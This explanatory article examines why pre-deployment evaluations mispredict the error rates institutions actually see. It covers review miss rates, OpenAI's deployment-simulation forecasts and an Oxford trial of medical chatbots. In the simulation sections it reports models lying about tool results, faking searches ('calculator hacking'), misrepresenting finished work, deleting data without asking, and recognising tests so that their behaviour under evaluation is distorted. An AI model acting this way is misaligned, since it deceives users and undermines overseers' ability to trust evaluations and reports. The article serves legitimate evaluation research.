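# Why pre-deployment model evaluations mispredict the error rates institutions actually experience

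## The usual calculation of how many AI errors get through

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer runs on an AI model before releasing it. The developer gives the model tasks, marks the results, and publishes many of the scores in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities and risks. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas, from cybersecurity to professional work, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. A buyer can learn from a system card roughly how often a model makes mistakes. But a hospital, law firm or government office that uses the model has its own checks, so the errors that affect it are the ones those checks miss. Analysts usually estimate the rate of these errors by multiplying the developer's error rate by the share of errors that reviewers miss. The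 multiplication is sound, but there is a problem with where the estimate of that share comes from.

Take a housing office that sends 1,000 letters a month to its tenants. An AI model drafts the letters, and a member of staff reads each one before it goes out. Suppose that 100 of the drafts contain a mistake, such as a wrong rent figure or a deadline that has already passed. Staff find and correct 80 of these. The other 20 reach tenants. Four quantities describe the month:

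- The error rate, p, is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong in a stated setting, before anyone checks them. Here it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that the checks detect and correct: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The miss rate, m, is the share of wrong outputs that pass the checks. It equals 1 − c, so 20%.
- The uncaught error rate, u, counts the wrong outputs that pass the checks as a share of all outputs: 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

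A reviewer here is anyone or anything that checks an output before use, including a program that looks up every rent figure in a database. The stated setting matters for p. Anthropic found that, on factual questions without access to reference material, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Whether its error rate rose depends on how one counts the questions a model declines.

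The four quantities fit together as

u = p × m

which for the office is 10% × 20% = 2%. Now a better model comes out, and in the office's kind of work only 2% of its drafts are wrong. The manager keeps the old miss rate and forecasts 2% × 20% = 0.4%, or four bad letters a month where there used to be twenty.

### Where the formula holds and where the forecast can fail

The formula is an arithmetic identity. Multiplying the fraction of letters with bad drafts by the fraction of bad drafts that were sent gives the bad letters sent as a fraction of all letters, because the number of bad drafts cancels. This holds for any model and any staff, provided that m describes how those staff handled that model's errors.

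*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on choosing which AI answers to review, proves a similar identity in which the denominator is the number of answers that nobody reviewed. If housing office staff read only 300 of the 1,000 letters, and those included 80 of the 100 bad ones, the 700 unread letters would contain 20 mistakes, a rate of 2.9%, while the rate over all 1,000 letters would still be 2%. According to the paper, reductions in leftover errors should be compared only within a single population, because the same gain in catching errors produces a larger reduction where errors are common.

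The manager's forecast combines p from the new model with m from the old one. This is valid only under the separability assumption, which is that m stays the same when the model, and therefore p, changes.

Two conditions must be met for it to hold. First, the new model's errors must be about as easy to spot, on average, as the old ones. Suppose 60 of the old model's 100 mistakes were misspelt names, all of which staff caught, and 40 were misapplied tenancy rules, of which staff caught half. The new model spells every name correctly and misapplies a rule in 20 letters. Staff who are as careful as before catch 10 of these errors, so the miss rate rises from 20% to 50% and u is 1%, two and a half times the forecast.

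Staff must also check as hard as they did before, and their attention may well fall once most drafts are fine. Formal models of review tend to account for this. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, write the accuracy of the final output as 1 − p(1 − q(e)), where e is the reviewer's effort and q(e) is the resulting chance of catching an error. This is u = p × m again, with a miss rate of 1 − q(e) that the reviewer in effect chooses. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes the miss rate depend on time. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average and the reviewer searches for V minutes, the chance of missing it is exp(−V/κ). With κ at five minutes, one of Lijo's illustrative values, the miss rate is 20% at eight minutes per letter and 45% at four. At four minutes per letter, the office's new model would produce an uncaught error rate of 0.9%, more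 than double what the manager expected, even if its mistakes were no harder to find.

### When a better model could mean more uncaught errors

A forecast can be badly off while the office is still better off than before. For uncaught errors actually to increase, the miss rate has to rise by enough to cancel the model's improvement, and it is easy to work out how much that is. Write p₀ and m₀ for the old model and p₁ and m₁ for the new one, with p₁ smaller than p₀. Uncaught errors rise if

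p₁ × m₁ > p₀ × m₀

and, dividing both sides by p₁ × m₀, this becomes

m₁ / m₀ > p₀ / p₁

After a model improves, uncaught errors rise only if the miss rate, m, grows by a larger factor than the error rate, p, shrinks. If the new model makes half as many errors, the miss rate must more than double for more errors to get through.

Because m cannot exceed 100%, the left-hand side cannot exceed 1/m₀. So if m₀ is already at least p₁/p₀, no deterioration in checking can push u above its old level. For example, halving the error rate cannot increase uncaught errors in an institution whose reviewers already miss half of all errors. In general, if the new model's raw error rate is no higher than the old uncaught error rate, the institution could stop checking altogether and let through no more errors than before.

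For the housing office, which starts at p = 10%, m = 20% and u = 2%, the arithmetic looks like this:

| New error rate | Forecast of u, with m still 20% | Miss rate at which u is back to 2% | u if staff catch nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.6% | 25% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 40% | 5% |
| 4% | 0.8% | 50% | 4% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 100% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.2% | out of reach | 1% |

So the manager's new model, with a 2% error rate, cannot increase the number of bad letters sent out, but that number could still be up to five times the forecast. A smaller improvement is riskier. If the error rate fell only from 10% to 8%, more bad letters would go out than before once staff missed more than one bad draft in four, up from one in five.

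The condition is also easiest to meet where checking is good. If an office's staff miss only 2% of bad drafts and its model's error rate halves, uncaught errors will rise once the miss rate passes 4%. Institutions with lax review already miss many errors, so their miss rate has little room to rise.

### The assumption in use

One careful study that makes this assumption is a simulation of payments in SNAP, the US food aid programme. States run SNAP, but the federal government has historically paid the full cost of the benefits. From October 2027, a state will have to pay a share of the cost if its payment error rate (the dollars it overpays or underpays, as a percentage of all benefits) is 6% or more. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a way for states to get below 6%. Before a payment goes out, an AI system reads the case file and flags possible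 mistakes, and an experienced member of staff reviews the flags.

The AI in this design looks for errors that caseworkers and applicants have already made, and doesn't draft anything itself. A better AI therefore means a higher detection rate, and the assumption changes slightly to say that staff correct the same share of flagged errors however good the flagging is. In the main simulation, the AI flags 80% of the errors that leave some trace in the file, and staff correct 80% of the real errors they review, each independently of the others. If staff review every flag, they correct 80% × 80% = 64% of the detectable errors. Neither the AI nor staff can detect income that an applicant never reported.

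Chohlas-Wood then varied one rate at a time, setting either AI detection or staff correction to 60% or 100% while holding the other at 80%. Of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above the 6% line, AI flagging alone brought 19 below it under the main assumptions, 17 when either rate dropped to 60%, and 21 when either rose to 100%. The counts were the same whichever rate changed, as one would expect if only the product of the two matters. A combined design, in which staff also search unflagged cases in order of predicted risk, brought 26 below the line under the main assumptions. It was somewhat more sensitive to staff correction than to AI detection, bringing 24 below the line with weaker correction and 25 with weaker detection, because staff do not search flagged cases a second time.

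No run of the simulation changed the detection rate and the correction rate together. Suppose detection improves from 80% to 100%, and staff become less exacting because the flags seem so thorough. If their correction rate falls to 64%, the gain disappears, and at 60% the state corrects fewer errors than it did with the weaker AI. The simulation also keeps the share of flags that point to a real error at 80% in these runs, so staff see the same proportion of false alarms with the better AI. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that performance in practice may differ, and proposes pilots to measure how accurately and quickly reviewers handle flags in their normal work. The main finding is that review guided by risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as the combined design in the median jurisdiction. That may well hold when both rates change, but nobody has tested it.

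A fixed review rate does similar work in a comparison of AI systems for hospitals. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, gave 16 systems 750 clinical audit questions, for instance whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Their procedure accepts the answers in which a system states high confidence and refers the others to a clinician. The underlying benchmark did not put every referred case through a human review, so they assumed that 90% of referred cases would end up right, whichever system had produced them. On the half of the cases they used to tune the procedure, the systems' unaided accuracy ran from 65.9% to 75.7%. (The 90% is not quite a catch rate, since it includes cases the AI had already got right.)

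The estimates depend heavily on that 90%. For Claude Sonnet 5, with 29.6% of cases going to review, Chatrath and colleagues estimate that the arrangement gets 85.6% of cases right, but about 27 of those percentage points come from the assumed 90%. They acknowledge this and warn that the referred cases may be harder under some policies than others. They also report how few of the referred cases clinicians could resolve before each verdict changes. The arrangement built on Claude Opus 5 still meets a 76% reliability target if clinicians resolve only 69% of them, which is more useful for a hospital to know than the 90%.

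OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which compares models with professionals on realistic work tasks, goes furthest, in effect setting m at zero. It estimates the time an AI-assisted task takes by adding the model's running time, an expert's review time and, whenever the model's work loses to the human version, the time to do the job by hand. The average review time is 109 minutes both for GPT-4o, whose work won 12.5% of comparisons, and for GPT-5, whose work won 39%. The formula assumes that the expert redoes every losing output, and it has no term for a bad one the expert fails to catch. That shortcut is tolerable for estimating speed and cost, but it would be a poor basis for predicting errors.

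Lawyers do not even have an old miss rate to carry over. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites research in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, so a firm can guess at p. But Williams finds no body of evidence on how likely a lawyer is to catch such errors, though court rules and bar guidance treat careful human review as sufficient protection.

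### Why analysts hold the miss rate fixed

Analysts have decent reasons for working this way. Before a release, nobody has used the new model in ordinary work, so its miss rate there cannot be measured yet. Even the old model's miss rate is hard to measure. The housing office has a record of the 80 drafts that staff corrected, but it learns about the other 20 only if tenants complain or someone rechecks the letters. Changing one input while holding the rest constant is also the normal way to find out which input matters. When an assumption is stated openly, as in the SNAP and hospital work, readers can replace it with their own number.

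The separability assumption is sometimes close to true. A program that looks up each citation in a legal database runs the same search whichever model wrote the brief. And when a model improves a great deal, the break-even condition often guarantees that uncaught errors will fall, though not by how much. The assumption is most harmful when an institution needs to know how much they will fall, for example to decide how many reviewers to keep or whether a residual error rate of 0.4% is safe enough.

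### Volume and severity

Even a correct u measures only part of the harm, because it is a rate and an office may send more letters when drafting is easier. At 0.4%, 40 mistakes a month reach tenants if the office sends ten thousand letters. That is twice as many as with the old model, when the rate was 2% and the office sent a thousand.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In *GDPval*, experts graded the outputs on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker, and rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, meaning things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. An error rate that counts all these failures equally is a poor measure of damage. The SNAP measure avoids part of the problem by counting dollars. Lijo calculates how long errors would have to take to fix before a tool stopped being worth using. A tool that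 saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each of those errors takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

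## The model's error rate in tests and in production

The manager of the housing office knew that 2% of the new model's drafts would be wrong. Before a release, a real manager would usually have only the developer's own tests to estimate that figure. Many of those tests greatly overstate how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use, and some miss problems altogether. In 2026 OpenAI tried a more direct method, called deployment simulation. It ran an unreleased model on recorded user conversations, forecast how often the model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Most forecasts were roughly the right size, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

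### Why test scores differ from error rates in use

Developers choose many test prompts because earlier models failed on them. OpenAI's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, a test made up of real user prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden sexual content in response to 6.7% of the relevant prompts. The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports a rate of about 0.11% of replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The test rate was therefore about 60 times the production rate for sexual content, and it was more than 1,200 times the production rate for graphic violence (16.9% against 0.014%).

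OpenAI warns in its system cards that the error rates from its tests do not represent average traffic. Readers cannot apply one standard correction to them, because the gap between tests and production differs so much between categories. GPT-5.4 failed no test prompts on non-violent crime or extremism, but in production it failed in both categories, at rates of 11.4 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies respectively.

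OpenAI's test of factual accuracy has a similar bias. It uses conversations in which users flagged a factual error, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that error rates on them will be much higher than in production. Because users can flag only the mistakes they notice, the test will also contain few of the overlooked mistakes that make up u.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) also notes that users put a model into far more situations than laboratory tests can cover. It proposes scoring developers on how well they use the results of one set of tests to predict the results of another set that they cannot run. If a developer's predictions were little better than chance, a regulator would have reason to distrust its claims about how the model will behave after deployment.

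Existing tests did not cover some failures, such as "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour when it released the model.

Error rates in tests and in production differ for three other reasons. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Models that search the web or edit files depend on outside systems, which a test can only imitate. And the measured error rate depends on the grader, the person or program that marks each output. Graders' mistakes matter most when errors are rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all of these but wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. The measured rate will be about 20 per 100,000, twice the true rate.

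### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues wanted test prompts that resembled ordinary use, so they took them from ordinary use. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sample. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Regenerate. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
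3. Audit. An automated pipeline searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. Freeze the graders and forecast. For each category of misbehaviour, the researchers write instructions for a grader, which is itself an AI model (GPT-5 Thinking). They then fix the instructions. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. Score the forecast. After release, the same grader with the same instructions marks a sample of the new model's real replies.

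If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies, for instance, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. Using the same grader throughout makes the forecast and the outcome comparable, but a constant grading mistake would go unnoticed because it would affect both equally. A good match shows that the simulation reproduces the graded error rate, which may differ from the true one.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Eleven of the 20 categories it tracked concern content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work it has not done. The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcomes.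 For the earlier models, they estimated retrospectively what a simulation would have predicted.

### How accurate the forecasts were

It is easiest to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases, the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases that also had Challenging Prompts results. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

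That is a large difference, but the sample is small. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model had failed any of the extremism prompts and the test therefore predicted no change. The advantage also disappears for the 14 smaller changes, where simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Over all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

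Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and realised rates by the smaller. A forecast of 5 or 20 per 100,000 is therefore off by a factor of two when the realised rate is 10. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. Forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast that nothing would change would probably correlate strongly as well, because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others whichever model is in use.

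The GPT-5.4 results include both very good and very bad forecasts. These are seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
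| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results three times as often as its predecessor, which nobody could have learned from the old model's record. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they rose by a fifth. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which the simulation predicted would almost vanish. Instead it tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

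How much does all this work add to simply assuming that each behaviour will stay as common as it was? The researchers compared the two forecasts with a standard score. If the grader flags K of N real replies, a forecast rate f scores

−[K log f + (N − K) log(1 − f)] / N

and the lower score is better, since it means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The study therefore found no overall gain over the old model's rates. A few common behaviours had a lot of influence on this average. The large success on lying about tools and the large failure on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking did much of the rest.

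Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation was a closer forecast than the old rate in 8 of those 11, but in only 3 of the other 9. Selecting categories this way favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is off by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11. Large changes matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model, but no one can tell before release which categories will have them.

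Williams and colleagues publicly registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. Those forecasts did not significantly beat either the old rates or Challenging Prompts. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use this later set. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in the figures for the competing forecasts, and both corrections made simulation look worse by comparison. Simulation still estimates rates better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the team says this result should no longer count as confirmatory. Few developers publish this much detail about a forecast that partly failed, and this openness makes the study more credible.

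### Errors from the environment and from the conversations

A simulation can go wrong because the replayed environment differs from the real product, or because users of the new model have different conversations from users of the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two with an extra simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own period in use. Call GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rate A when it replays conversations from GPT-5.2's period (the actual forecast), B when it replays conversations from its own period, and C in production. Then

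A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

The ratio A/B reflects only the change in conversations, because A and B use the same model and environment. B/C reflects only the change in environment. These two effects can cancel out. If the older conversations double the error rate and the artificial environment halves it, the forecast will look perfect despite both distortions.

Differences between the test and production environments accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't do much about how people will use a new product.

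The error from changing conversations may not be as small in other cases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one chatbot, only a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, since people might then ask for different things. The models are also no longer recent, as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) dates from November.

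Even for a single model, p changes over time. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to its models' standing instructions during those periods. The researchers conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best ones to replay for forecasting. An error rate that a buyer measures in one month may also be out of date by the next, even if the model is the same.

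### Simulating tools

Copying the environment is hardest when the model acts on outside systems. A coding agent, for instance, may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. Researchers can rarely restore all those systems to their state during the original conversation. They also cannot safely run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might delete data or leak secrets, which are among the failures they are trying to forecast.

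Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate the coding agent's tools. When the agent issued a command, the simulator wrote a plausible version of the real tool's response. It had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only versions of network services. The material came from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

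To check realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half the time. The simulation fooled it 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% with all of them. That is a good result, although the researchers had spent eight rounds refining both the simulator and the judge. When OpenAI later repeated the test with newer models, the simulation fooled the judge about 42% of the time.

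### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. It could bias the measured error rate p in either direction. A model might behave better because it expects to be graded, or be careless because it treats the task as a toy problem with no consequences.

Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

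| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests | about 100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The model classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests. It relied mostly on obvious format clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms in production came from users informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments, both of which resemble tests.

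These measures capture different things. The near-100% figures describe what a model can work out when asked directly, with the whole transcript in view. They don't show that it had the thought while doing the task, or that the thought changed what it did. In the capability tests, the model never said in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test, though it often reasoned about grading far more than it did in production. The strongest evidence of distortion comes from the alignment tests, where a monitor reading the model's reasoning judged that awareness affected decisions more than it did in the simulations.

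The close match between simulation and production may not last. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI notes that the comparison with the original sessions is rough because several models produced them, and reports that metagaming was about equally common in simulation and production. Still, a rate twelve times that of the original sessions is a reason for caution.

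Astra expressed awareness of being tested still more often in artificial scenarios created by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It did so in 41% of runs at one high reasoning-effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how well Astra is aligned.

### Forecasts in later system cards

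OpenAI published more forecasts of this kind in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and the misrepresentation of finished work to fall by about 30%. OpenAI compared simulations of the two models so that any constant bias in the method would cancel out. It counted changes as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

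OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations to see how well the simulation matched production. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for the model's conduct. These figures measure only the error due to the environment, so they aren't directly comparable with the errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

The card contains no proper check on the previous round of forecasts. OpenAI had changed the simulation too much since the GPT-5.5 system card to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's later behavior, and it promised to make such comparisons a priority in future. Until a developer scores several releases in a row with the same method, readers will have little basis for judging its next forecast.

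OpenAI could partly check the simulation's predictions for coding agents used inside the company. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the model, it found a similar increase. Astra then had fewer such flags in simulation, with 34 in the 54,218 tasks (0.063%) against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). OpenAI treats these results as evidence about risk within the company, because its employees use the models differently from its customers.

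### Public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public dataset, to find out whether outsiders could get useful results. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

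The average forecast based on WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These results are surprisingly good for old conversations with much weaker models, but they would be an unreliable basis for choosing between two products that perform similarly.

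Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked more closely at where public chat data fails as a substitute for production data. Across five models and 19 categories, 95% of the predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. WildChat contains little that would provoke these behaviors. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

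Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the model's own conduct rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, an auditing tool developed at Anthropic that generates test conversations, the two rankings were almost the same. An OpenAI model did the grading for the WildChat ranking, and they concede that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. A buyer also can't tell from a ranking how many errors to expect.

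### Which error rate an institution needs

The main study excluded the traffic that would interest most institutions. It left out ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations, and the API, through which companies build the models into their own software. It also left out every conversation with an attached file. A hospital that summarises patient records or a law firm that reviews contracts would use the models almost entirely in these ways. The forecasts cover mostly private users who typed or pasted their questions into a chatbot and allowed OpenAI to use the conversations.

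They are also forecasts of misbehaviour, but most mistakes at work are more ordinary. The category "fabricated facts", for example, covers only cases in which the model presents a statement as true although its reasoning indicates that it is untrue. If the housing office's model misreads a table and states the wrong rent, with no sign in its reasoning that the figure is wrong, the error belongs to none of the 20 categories. OpenAI says the method could estimate any property of a model's replies, which seems right, but it has not published such a test for everyday mistakes.

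Each simulation replayed a single turn. Williams and colleagues tried longer replays in preliminary work and found no meaningful improvement, at least for chat. But an office may build a document over many exchanges, with an early mistake carrying through to the end. The simulations also can't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

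Most importantly for calculating u, the study measured what the model wrote before anyone checked it, so it has no miss rate. The behaviours it tracks may also be hard for reviewers to catch. The graders could read the model's private reasoning when they judged its conduct, and Sheahan and Carroll found that concealed uncertainty was much harder to measure without it. Staff who read a finished letter don't see that reasoning.

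Errors in estimating the two rates multiply. If the housing office's error rate is 3% instead of 2%, a miss by the median factor in OpenAI's study, and hurried staff overlook 45% of mistakes instead of 20%, then u is 1.35%, more than three times the manager's forecast of 0.4%.

The office could improve its estimate of p without help from OpenAI. It could give the new model the requests behind last month's 1,000 letters and ask an experienced colleague to mark the drafts carefully. This would be a small deployment simulation with the relevant documents and kinds of error. At a true error rate of 2%, it would reveal about 20 mistakes, enough for a rough estimate. But staff wrote those requests for the old model, and they may well ask the new one for different things.

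## Errors that arise between the model and the person asking

People can end up with a wrong answer even when the model would have answered a complete question correctly, because they leave out an important fact or misunderstand a good reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from an Oxford trial of medical advice. Given the full facts of a case, three AI models named a relevant medical condition 94.9% of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models about the same cases did so less than 34.5% of the time, and a control group without the models did better.

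### How the Oxford trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to decide what was worth mentioning.

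The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined they were the patient in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. Most did this for two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. An answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

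| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentions one in conversation with a participant | Picks the best course of action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants in all three treatment groups named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. This was significantly worse than the control group, although the paper's abstract describes it as no better. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. It succeeded more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

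The results for choosing a course of action are less dramatic. Participants with a model chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. But the models alone averaged only 56.3%, which means many of these mistakes came from the models. Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than the people using it. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

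The scoring rule may exaggerate the gap in identifying conditions. It didn't penalise wrong guesses, so it favoured long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The rule can't explain why participants did worse than the control group, because the researchers scored both groups the same way.

### Where the information was lost

The conversations show two large losses, the first before the model had made any suggestion. To see why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users later mentioned more symptoms, unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did.

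One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) recounts. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got narrow answers. One withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later.

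Blame is harder to assign in the best-known pair of transcripts. Two participants described the same headache to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it had come on suddenly and was the worst headache ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. The other called it a terrible headache, and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. The scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. The second participant had left out an important clue, the sudden onset. But meningitis was also on the doctors' list for this case, and a stiff neck with light sensitivity should have been enough for GPT-4o to raise it. GPT-4o could also have asked how the headache began.

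The models also made more obvious mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on one incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

The second loss came after the model had replied. About 69% of conversations mentioned a relevant condition, but only half as many final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%. Participants had received correct suggestions mixed with wrong ones and could rarely tell them apart. One said they chose their answer because the AI had seemed pretty confident.

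Users may not notice these errors. People who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend AI models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done worse than that group at naming conditions.

### Benchmarks and simulated patients as predictors

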